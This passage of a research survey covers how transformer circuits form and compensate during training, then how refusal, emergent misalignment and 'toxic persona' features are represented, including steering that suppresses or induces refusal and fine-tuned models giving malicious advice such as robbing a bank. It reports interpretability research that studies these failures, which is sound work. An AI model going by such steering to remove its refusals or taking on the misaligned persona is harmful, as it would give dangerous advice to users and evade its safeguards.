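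The results resemble those of the small model, in which supplying one of three parts shortens the delay and supplying two removes the plateau. Using a similar model with three vectors in place of three numbers, the researchers showed that when all the vectors are near zero, moving each a small distance ε toward its target reduces the loss in proportion to ε³, or to ε² if there are only two vectors. The comparison with the real network is not exact, because supplying the previous-token step also separated signals that the network would normally have had to disentangle.

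A partly formed component can already help the model learn. In another experiment, the researchers fixed one induction head's attention so that it only partly favored the correct label, and they varied the strength of this bias. When the bias was strong, the loss fell smoothly from the start. As they weakened it, the loss fell more slowly, and with no bias the usual plateau returned.

The speed at which each subcircuit is learned also depends on different features of the data. Adding more kinds of character slowed learning only for matching, while adding more labels slowed it only for copying. Either change delayed the whole circuit, so one slow part is enough to hold it back.

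A ready-made part helps only if the rest of the network can use its output. The researchers took the first layer from a fully trained network and trained a new second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization than when they came from different ones, even though the first layer worked well in both cases. A part learned for another task may therefore save less training time than the small model suggests.

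Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied the same process mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and they observed that three of these account for the emergence of the induction head. The time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the input length. The three dimensions need not correspond to Singh and colleagues' three subcircuits, but both studies explain the sudden change by a small number of quantities that develop together.

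### A circuit both redundant and jointly formed

The finished network in Singh and colleagues' experiment had many more induction heads than it needed. All eight heads in the second layer behaved somewhat like induction heads. The strongest, Head 3, reached 98 percent accuracy with the other seven switched off. Removing Head 3 alone lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. This redundancy arose even though the researchers had not used dropout.

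The heads' contributions add up, since the loss fell each time the researchers switched on another head, going from strongest to weakest. Near-perfect accuracy makes the heads look like alternatives, because once the right label is well ahead, extra support cannot change the answer.

The earlier step is redundant too. Three heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, and each can bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance accuracy. The connections are many-to-many. One previous-token head supports three induction heads, and Head 3 can use any of the three previous-token heads. The best single pair of a previous-token head and an induction head reached 90 percent accuracy when the information to be copied was left intact.

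Both steps are still needed despite the redundancy within each. When the researchers removed all three previous-token heads but kept the information to be copied, accuracy fell to 70 percent. Removing the three heads barely reduced accuracy when the second layer's attention patterns were kept unchanged. The previous-token heads therefore mainly determine where the induction heads attend.

The researchers also trained networks with only one second-layer head active. Every such network learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network. Head 3 learned fastest alone and was also the first to emerge when all eight heads trained together. This fits a race in which the path with the best start wins. Across five random initializations, heads that learned faster alone tended to end up stronger, though the relationship was fairly loose.

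However, a race between separate copies does not explain all the results. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but one of the slowest when trained alone. Training Head 3 with just one other head was almost as fast as training all eight. In the small model, a slower copy barely speeds up the leading one unless they share a part. Shared previous-token heads could explain some of the difference, since any induction head that starts to work creates a training signal that improves them. The clamping experiments did not test this explanation.

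The small model also doesn't explain why the later heads kept developing after Head 3 had nearly solved the task. Singh and colleagues considered whether the later heads form to correct the remaining errors, and found mixed evidence. Head 3 alone gave the wrong answer on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, and the other heads mostly did worse than usual on those sequences, which counts against the idea. But when they gave every head perfect attention and compared only how well each copied, two of the later heads made almost no mistakes on the labels that Head 3 got wrong most often.

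### Heads that start alike and divide the work

In the induction experiment, several heads ended up performing the same function. In other tasks, heads first learn the same function and later learn different ones. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies one-layer transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve. These twelve form three groups of four, and some groups matter more than others.

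At first, all three heads attended to the most important group. One head then moved to the next group while the other two stayed, and eventually each head attended to a different group. At each stage, the network learned where to attend and what to write at the same time.

The heads that stay with the old group also compensate for the one that moves to a new group. While the moving head still attends partly to its old group, the output it is learning for the new group adds errors to the prediction. The remaining heads learn to cancel those errors, and the cancellation fades once the head has moved. This resembles erasure, but it develops through weight changes over many training steps, whereas self-repair after an ablation happens within a single forward pass, with the weights fixed.

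The heads can separate only if they start out different. When Yüksel and colleagues gave all the heads identical starting weights, each head received the same updates and the network never got past the first group. Small random differences were enough for the heads to separate, and larger ones sped this up. Identical copies are therefore of little use for learning something new, as with the ten identical copies in the small model.

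In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found similar stages in a mathematical model. In their task, a single layer of attention heads has to find the one token in a sequence that carries a signal, while the other tokens are pure noise. If the signal has an average direction, all the heads quickly align with it. After a plateau they begin to differ, learning the strongest remaining feature of the signal first.

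The heads' alignment with these remaining features starts out tiny and random, then grows exponentially. The wait is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the inverse of the initial alignment, as for two jointly required parts in the small model. It varies from run to run because the initial alignment depends on the starting weights.

Redundant heads can persist even when they do harm. In this model, standard attention cannot switch a head off, so a head not aligned with the signal keeps adding noise. Sagitova and colleagues note that redundant heads become harmless in a different solvable model, based on linear regression. Spare heads in a trained network are therefore poor evidence that they persisted because they were useful. Both this theory and Yüksel and colleagues' analysis cover a single layer of attention, so neither describes a circuit that spans two layers, such as the induction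 circuit.

### Sudden changes with other explanations

A sudden change does not by itself show that a behavior has jointly required parts. A model usually sees more data as it receives more updates, and either could trigger the change. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training small BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, on fixed datasets of different sizes. They kept the version of each model from the point in training where it did best on held-out text. Heads that track grammatical relations between words were largely absent with small datasets and appeared sharply over a narrow range of larger ones.

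They then analyzed a version of the signal-finding task in which they could calculate the best solution for a given amount of data. Below a critical amount, the solution that best fits the training examples has no specialized heads, so training for longer would not produce them. As the amount of data grows, the best solution includes more features, added one at a time from strongest to weakest. The calculation depends on an assumption they have not proved for this task, but their simulations agree with its predictions.

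In the small model, by contrast, the complete mechanism is always the best solution, but training is slow to reach it. A late, sudden improvement could have either cause. The two causes can also be closely related. Catteau and colleagues show that, in one limiting case, the shape of the loss near the starting point determines both how much data specialization needs and how long it takes.

They also found that when the penalty on large weights was low, two heads sometimes diverged by fitting chance patterns in the training examples, and neither learned the feature that would have improved predictions. Different attention patterns are therefore not enough to show that heads have divided a task between them.

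A sudden change has also appeared in a much larger model, OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) examined its retrieval heads, which copy information the model needs from far back in a text. To find them, Bayram hid a random passphrase in a long passage, asked the model for it, and counted the heads whose strongest attention fell on the passphrase in more than a tenth of the tests.

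Across 45 checkpoints, the count stayed near 100 until the model had trained on about 2 trillion tokens. It then rose about 3.5-fold and settled mostly between 300 and 449. Bayram calls the rise abrupt but does not claim a formal phase transition. Because the checkpoints all come from one training run, the rise could reflect that run's data, optimizer or learning-rate schedule.

The count is also uncertain. The released model had only 87 retrieval heads. Changing the set of text lengths in the test only moved the count between 81 and 95, far too little to explain the difference from the later training copies. Still, disabling all 87 heads together reduced the model's accuracy at recalling the passphrase from 100 percent to zero, while disabling 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect.

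The rise in OLMo-2 differs from the formation of a first induction circuit. About 100 heads already met the definition before the count jumped, and the released model recalls passphrases perfectly with fewer than that. The jump added many more heads of the same kind, but the counts do not show whether the model could already retrieve information before then.

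## How circuits change after a behavior is learned, and why compensation arises

Training usually continues long after a model has learned a behavior, and the parts that produce it can keep changing. Most studies examine only the finished model, so the mechanism they find may have replaced the one that first worked. If so, its structure is poor evidence of how the model learned the behavior, including whether training had to build many parts at once. Explanations for compensation also differ on when during training it should appear.

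### Grammar: from hundreds of neurons to a few dozen

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. The test sentences came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and a model got credit for a pair only if it preferred the right verb in both.

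All the models learned agreement early. Up to step 512 of 143,000, they preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and got fewer than 2 percent of the pairs right. By step 2,000, median accuracy was 96.9 percent for the ten smaller models, and Pythia-1B reached 99.0 percent. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 91.7 and 94.8 percent, respectively. The early rise may have been more gradual than it looks, because a growing tendency toward plural verbs doesn't raise accuracy until it outweighs the preference for singular ones.

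To find the parts responsible, the researchers measured the agreement gap, which is the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They then applied two tests:

necessity = (gap − gap after mean ablation) / gap

sufficiency = (gap − gap after swap) / (gap − gap on the partner sentence)

In the swap, a component takes the activation it has on the partner sentence. The second formula compares the same two verbs in the same order throughout, so the gap on the partner sentence is negative. For example, the intact Pythia-1B has a gap of 3.48 on the original sentence and −3.48 on the partner. Ablating one set of components lowers the original gap to 0.76, so their necessity is 2.72/3.48, or 78 percent. Swapping them instead changes it to −2.29, so their sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83 percent. The rest of the network still processes the original sentence during the swap, so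 high sufficiency means that the components can override the other signals about the subject, not that they can do the task alone.

The table shows Pythia-1B at successive points in training. The second column estimates how many top-ranked MLP neurons at the subject's position are needed to reach 50 percent on both tests. The other columns give each head's score, the lower of its two test results.

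| Training step | Subject neurons | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | 3.5% or less |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The neurons changed less than the heads. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000. As head 13.7 became more important, many neurons that had fed head 15.7 came to feed 13.7 instead. Both routes worked during the transition, so the new head could take over gradually without the model losing the agreement behavior.

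Yao and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of parts that carries most of the signal in the finished model. They started with 21 neurons, some hand-picked, and removed the three that mattered least. The remaining 18 neurons and head 13.7 are the components in the worked example above. Ten neurons respond to plural subjects, head 13.7 carries the information to the end of the phrase, and eight later neurons adjust the verb, some by opposing the correct verb. Using every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raised necessity to only 83 percent and sufficiency to only 88 percent.

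Head 15.2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number, so the small set is not the complete mechanism. Head 13.7 contributed almost nothing when the model first learned the task, but ablating it alone in the finished model removes two thirds of the gap. Someone who saw only the finished model might wrongly conclude that agreement had depended on this head from the start.

Most of the smaller models followed a similar path. Six of the ten needed between 462 and 766 subject neurons at step 2,000 and between 6 and 29 at the end. The other four departed from the pattern:

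- In seeds 2 and 9, the set shrank to about two dozen neurons and later grew to 48 and 58, keeping nearly all the earlier ones.
- In seed 3, the training loss suddenly spiked. The model could still do agreement, but none of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 were among the 30 at the end.
- In seed 4, a later spike destroyed much of the ability, and the model had to relearn it. Its set went from 35 neurons to 255, with only one in common.

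Four of the ten runs had the same leading head at step 2,000 and at the end, and none kept the same top three heads.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit served as a scaffold for the sparser one, but they did not test this or examine how the hundreds of early neurons interacted. The large number of neurons is consistent with many small contributions that add up, which training could have built in any order, but it doesn't rule out that some neurons depended on others.

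### Heads that come and go

Induction heads also change after the model has learned to continue a repeated sequence. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three models at checkpoints across training: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The test sequences consisted of random tokens, with a pair A B followed later by a second A. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to the other positions on average.

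Of the heads that met this definition when induction heads first appeared, at the end of training, or both, only about a third met it at both times. In OLMo 1B, new heads came to meet the definition and none stopped meeting it. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads also stopped meeting it. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE at first attended to B more than 150 times as strongly as to other positions, but by the end of training the ratio was 3 or less.

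To see whether these heads still mattered, Xu ablated them and measured how often the model predicted B. In Pythia 1B, ablating the heads that later dropped out lowered this rate by 10.2 percentage points when they formed, but had no real effect at the end of training. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token of any text. In OLMoE, one former induction head still contributed 3.1 points because it had become a duplicate-token head, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current token. Another OLMoE head, which had never been an induction head, also found duplicates and contributed 3.2 points. Some of the apparent turnover was therefore heads changing roles within the same mechanism.

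Xu describes the heads that became sinks as retired, but the ablation does not fully establish this. Removing an idle backup head would also have little effect while the heads it backs up still work, and Xu did not remove the current induction heads at the same time. The accuracy figures come from a difficult test. By the end of training, the models predicted B only about 4 to 5 percent of the time, less than when the heads first formed. Each model was trained only once, so another run might replace different heads.

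Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a similar mixture of stability and change on more tasks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and, at each checkpoint, searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. On the task of choosing between two names, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training across model sizes, as the models improved at the task or just before. Individual heads later weakened or lost their function, but the circuit still carried out the same steps. Larger models had larger circuits, whose membership was generally more stable.

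Their search estimates the effect of removing each connection, so it may overlook alternatives. A head that disappears from the circuit might still be able to perform its earlier function. Even so, the three studies agree that a finished circuit is better evidence of which steps a behavior needs than of which components, or how many, first carried them out.

### Copying before suppression

The steps can also appear at different times. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found in *Copying Before Suppression* that Pythia models do worse than chance on the name task for a period early in training. During this period, they prefer "John" in the Mary and John sentence. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 31.7 percent of the time, though its predictions of ordinary text kept improving throughout the period. Nine other training runs of the same model showed a similar dip in accuracy.

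This happens because the model learns to copy the repeated name before it learns to suppress it. One group of attention heads made the wrong answer more likely. Replacing their output with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated raised the right name's margin by 0.80 in Pythia-160M. When the name these heads read at its first mention was replaced, they made the new name more likely instead, so they were copying.

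In the finished model, head 8.9 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. At step 2,000, the head gave that word less than 1 percent of its attention. At step 3,000, it gave the word 85 percent, and the model was recovering.

To test whether the head's development could explain the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the model from step 2,000 and changed nothing else. The margin rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35 percent of the way to its final value. The same experiment produced 68 percent of the rise in Pythia-410M and about 40 percent in Pythia-1B. The early network could therefore already use the mature head, and the head did not depend on parts that formed later. The head's own attention and output weights may still have had to develop together, since attending to "John" helps here only if the head also lowers that name's score.

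The researchers do not know why copying comes first. They suggest that suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or that the training data may determine the order. Either way, the copying heads formed while they were making this task worse. Gradient descent reduces the average error over all the training text, so it can build a part that harms one behavior if the part helps elsewhere. Another behavior may later use that part, and nothing in the finished circuit shows that it was once harmful.

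### Why networks compensate at all

Dropout is not necessary for compensation, because McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout as a cause, and it may still strengthen compensation in models trained with it.

McGrath and colleagues were puzzled by compensation because it protects against damage that never occurs in normal use, and so seems to waste parameters. They suggested that it might help during training. If gradient descent occasionally breaks components, networks that tolerate such failures would have an advantage. While one head is broken, for example, training might strengthen others that do the same job, and if the first head then recovers, the network has more than one head that can do it. They present this "natural dropout" as conjecture. They also note that others have suggested superposition as an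 explanation, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

The loss spikes in seeds 3 and 4 of Pythia-410M show that training can disrupt a working mechanism. In both runs the new circuit used more neurons than the old one, but the researchers did not test whether any of those neurons were spares. Spares could also be left behind when one head replaces another in ordinary training. In Pythia-1B, however, the score of head 15.7 fell from 49.4 to 3.9 percent after another head took over. An old route can therefore lose most of its influence even when nothing in training is designed to remove it.

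Rushing and Nanda favor an explanation that does not require damage during training. Their iterative inference hypothesis is that the residual stream holds a running prediction of the next token, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to perform the same task, such as copying a name. The first to act also leaves a signal that the task is done, so later heads do less. If an experimenter ablates the first head, that signal is missing and a later head performs the task.

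If a head's output includes a signal that the job is done, adding that output back into the head's own input should make the head do less. When this was tested, the direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium fell in proportion to how much of its output was added. Other heads did more, and some showed a mixture of both responses, so the signal is not universal.

The hypothesis fits the backup name movers, which respond to the same cue as the name movers. It fits less well with previous-token and induction heads, which Rushing and Nanda believe go unrepaired, or with circuits like the one for the name task, where later heads need specific information from earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 70B are also some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. If every late layer corrected the current guess, skipping one should noticeably change what the layers after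 it compute, but in the second half of that model the changes were small.

The standing opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe explains what happens at the moment of ablation. The opposing components also responded when the researchers disturbed the signal by an unrelated method, so the response does not depend on one type of intervention. But this does not explain why training creates the opposition. One possible reason is that it reduces overconfidence, as McDougall and colleagues found for a copy-suppression head, which would be useful even if no component ever failed.

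Some compensation may serve no function. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation can put a network into an internal state that no text would produce and that it was never trained to handle. The change in the final normalization is one accidental form of repair, and they suspect there are others.

Compensation may also be part of a more general ability to recover from bad input. Garg and Beck found in September 2026 that small transformers trained only on intact number sequences could continue sequences with some of the numbers altered or missing. In their ten-layer model, turning off all eight heads in one layer barely affected this recovery, on average across the layers tested. The model had no MLP layers, so this removed everything the layer contributed.

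This makes a common cause plausible, but Garg and Beck treat the two kinds of recovery as related but distinct. When they trained the model further on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, the corruption rate at which it still got half its answers right rose from 40 to 90 percent. Measuring self-repair before and after such training would test the connection, but they did not do this.

### When compensation should appear

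The explanations are compatible, since different kinds of compensation may have different causes, but they lead to different expectations about training. Most of the expectations in the table are inferences from the explanations, and the researchers did not state them in this form.

| Explanation | When compensation should appear | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | In models trained with it, more strongly at higher rates | Equal compensation at every dropout rate |
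| Components breaking during training | After disruptions, mainly for the parts they affected | No increase after loss spikes |
| Iterative inference | Once several layers can do the same job | No response from later heads that can do the job |
| Standing opposition | When opposing components form | Strong repair before there is any opposition to release |
| Rescaling | Once components write in similar directions | Little change in the final divisor after ablation |
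| General recovery from bad input | Alongside tolerance of damaged text | Tolerance that rises while self-repair does not |

No published study appears to have measured self-repair across checkpoints, so these expectations remain untested. Xu and Dahiya and Blondin ablated heads early and late in training, but they measured the total effect without comparing it with the lost direct effect, so their results do not show how much the rest of the model compensated.

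The missing experiment looks feasible because each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, and Rushing and Nanda's formula requires only the change in a logit and the change in a head's direct effect. Because heads change function during training, researchers would have to select heads again at each checkpoint. They would also need to remove a similar direct contribution each time, as Gupta and colleagues did when comparing model sizes. Otherwise, an apparent increase in self-repair might only reflect the growing strength of the heads they removed.

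The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B would be a good place to start studying when compensation arises. When the model first learned agreement, the circuit's two main heads were in the last layer, where only the final normalization can change in response to their removal. A head in layer 13 later took over, and some neurons in the next two layers push the output away from the correct verb. If they do this less when that head is ablated, the model acquired this form of compensation only after it had learned agreement.

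## Refusal, misaligned character and hidden objectives inside language models

Most of the circuits that researchers have traced in detail determine which name, verb or label a model outputs. To study what a model pursues or refuses to do, researchers have more often looked for a direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed pattern across the stream's dimensions. A single number measures the strength of the signal along a direction, and changing it can change whether a model refuses a request or gives malicious advice. Even when a behavior depends on a single direction, many components may be needed to produce it.

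### A direction is not a mechanism

Because the residual stream is a sum, the signal along any direction is also a sum, to which every earlier component can contribute.

Suppose the signal has a strength of 6. The table gives four ways in which attention heads could produce it.

| How the heads produce the signal | Loss of signal when an experimenter removes one head |
|---|---|
| One head writes 6 | 6 |
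| Six heads write 1 each | 1 |
| One head writes 6, using information from an earlier head | 6, for either head |
| One head writes 6, and a backup writes 6 if the first is missing | 0 |

Erasing the whole signal causes a 6-unit drop in all four networks. Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the stream. Its effect is also the same across the four networks, because it supplies the signal without using the heads that normally write it. Both experiments show that later parts of the network respond to the signal, but not how many components write it, whether those components back each other up, or how many later components read it.

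The same caution applies to changes that training makes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lee and colleagues (2024) as evidence that a few directions can describe a broad change in behavior such as toxicity. But small contributions along one direction add up, so training a model to prefer some answers over others could slightly adjust thousands of neurons and still look like a shift along a single direction.

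### Refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction with a large causal effect on whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues examined whether other kinds of refusal share this direction in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They assembled 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crime, questions that assume the model has a body, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless questions that models wrongly refuse. In three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed a direction for each set by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average activity on that set.

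The directions differed considerably. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

Yet steering with different directions had much the same effect. The researchers balanced their test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma with any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92 percent. The clearest exception was in Qwen-7B, where the direction for incomplete questions left both rates close to 50 percent. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. For example, the direction from questions about having a body made the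 model stress that it was not human.

The similar rates are partly a ceiling effect. At these strengths the models refused nearly everything, which would hide differences between the directions. Refusal rates approached the ceiling a little more slowly with the directions for unclear or unsupported requests.

Joad and colleagues looked for shared parts using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a short list of active features, each with its own direction. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while many others belonged to one style or subject. The 11 directions could therefore be different mixtures of overlapping features that have similar effects because they share this core. However, the core does not account for all of refusal, since models without the safety direction still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the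 requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) separates the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. It compares harmful requests with questions about the model's own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?" Gemma 2 9B declines both, but it tends to talk about harm in the first case and about being a language model in the second. Adding the harmful-content direction to the questions about instructions raised the rate of words about harm and safety from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The model still declined more than 80 percent of these prompts, so the main change was in how it explained its refusals.

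The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect, raising the frequency of words about being a language model from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that the harmful-content direction carries both the category of the request and the vocabulary of the refusal, while the other direction carries mainly the category.

They also asked whether refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model have separate circuits, or whether two detectors feed one shared circuit. Disabling features linked to harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 percent. Disabling features linked to questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions from 100 to 35 percent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 percent. The second result is weaker than it looks, because most of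 the lost refusals became evasive answers instead of compliance.

Khindkar and Povarova repeated the test at three depths and concluded that two circuits were more likely. But in the deepest layer they tested, disabling the harmful-content features affected both kinds of refusal, as one would expect if the routes partly join near the output. The experiment used only 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind, too few to establish whether the circuits are separate.

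There is some evidence of compensation in refusal. Joad and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found "hydra" refusal features, which stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. These features resemble backup heads, but they may activate gradually rather than switch on suddenly, because an SAE treats a feature as inactive whenever its signal is below a threshold. Varying the strength of the intervention, as Ahmad and colleagues did for judgments of truth, would distinguish the two.

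Some of the mechanisms behind refusal also exist before safety training. Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues showing that models refuse some requests before any instruction training, and that refusal directions from instruction-trained models also work in these earlier versions. Later training probably strengthens mechanisms that formed during pretraining. Neither Joad and colleagues nor Khindkar and Povarova tracked how the components of refusal formed or measured interactions between individual components.

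### A character that fine-tuning strengthens

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice in eight subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

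Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, o3-mini. The model received only a score for each of its answers, with no examples of bad advice to imitate. The researchers take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

To find that representation, they trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pretraining text. They then searched its 2.1 million features as follows:

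1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same test questions, and select the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
2. Steer the original model with each of these features and keep the ten that most increase misaligned answers.
3. Steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction and check whether misaligned answers become rarer.
4. Examine the texts on which each feature is most active.

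The strongest feature, called the toxic persona, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by asking it to play a character. Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, satire or fiction. Steering toward the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

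The researchers' explanation closely resembles the additive case. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice then strengthens the bad characters, because each of them makes the incorrect answers more likely. Strengthening them slightly reduces the error immediately, so training does not have to build a new mechanism first. The model also misbehaves more broadly, because the same characters behave badly in other situations.

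Experiments with mixed data fit this account. When 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was more active than normal, but a standard test detected no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad examples for health advice and 75 percent for code. Each mixture was used to train a separate model, so these results don't show stages of one training run.

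The effects of the ten features varied. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire feature produced factual errors. No single feature produced a pattern of misbehavior that matched any fine-tuned model's. This suggests that the models' misbehavior comes from a mixture of partial tendencies, but the researchers steered with one feature at a time, so they did not test whether the tendencies add up or depend on one another.

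*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. When the researchers traced the features that affected behavior to a million web documents from a pretraining dataset, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features originate in pretraining, but only retraining without such stories would show whether the features depend on them.

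### Why the broad change is easier than the narrow one

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that models can learn to give bad medical advice while otherwise behaving normally if the training loss includes an extra penalty based on KL divergence. Without that penalty, models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converged on the same direction for general misalignment. This general solution achieved a lower loss than the narrow one, was less sensitive to disturbance, and had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text.

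One possible reason is that the narrow behavior needs an extra part to recognize the subject and confine the bad advice to it, while the general behavior only needs to strengthen a signal that many later components already use. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions as directions, and that comparison does not show whether the solutions' components differ in this way.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports a similar convergence in the weights. Fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes them in similar ways, and models with weights partway between those of two misaligned models are misaligned too. If each task had created its own set of parts that only work together, combining the weights this way would probably have weakened both sets. The reported result would be expected if the tasks strengthen the same existing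 parts, but it doesn't show how those parts combine.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve characters. They argue that because the directions of a network's features overlap, which is called superposition, strengthening one feature also strengthens nearby harmful features, in proportion to how similar their directions are. On this account, a model can acquire a harmful tendency that doesn't improve its performance on the training examples, simply because that tendency lies close to one that does improve it.

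### Five attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components that produce the misalignment direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, respectively. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then inserted each fine-tuned attention head's output into the original model, one head at a time, and measured how far this moved the residual stream toward that direction at layer 23.

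The search covered 368 heads. Three of them, 18.3, 21.1 and 21.4, were among the top five in all three copies. The researchers then generated answers from each fine-tuned model with its own top five heads reset to contribute what they would have in the original model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
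| Misaligned answers, top five heads reset | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Misaligned answers, five random heads reset | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Share of misaligned answers removed | 41% | 75% | 73% |
| Top five heads' share of the shift along the direction | 22% | 48% | 52% |

Resetting about 1 percent of the model's heads removed roughly three quarters of the misaligned answers in two of the copies, without making the answers less coherent. The random heads came from the same layers, so the heads' depth alone does not explain the result.

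After the five heads were reset in the medical copy, more than half of the misaligned answers remained. Putting the same five heads into the original model (last row of the table) also shows that much of the shift along the direction had other sources. These could include lower-ranked heads, MLP layers (which the fine-tuning also changed), or the heads in layer 23 itself (which the search did not cover). Other components might also have compensated when the five heads were reset.

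The search method could also have missed heads that work only alongside other changed heads, because it restores parts one at a time. The top five therefore probably look more independent than a complete list would.

Fine-tuning may not have changed these heads themselves. A head's output can differ because its own weights changed or because it received different input from earlier layers, and the experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

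Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, the transplants restored between 59 and 119 percent of the heads' original effect on how strongly a model preferred bad answers to good ones. The copies seem to use these heads in similar ways. This similarity is easier to explain if the heads already had a suitable role in the original model. However, all three copies started from that model, and the final tests used only nine prompts. For the medical copy, the fall in misaligned answers could plausibly be between about 6 and 27 percentage points.

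The study did not test compensation directly, compare the five heads' combined effect with their separate effects, or track the heads during fine-tuning. So we don't know whether their effects add up, whether the heads can substitute for one another, or whether all five are needed.

### How general the change is

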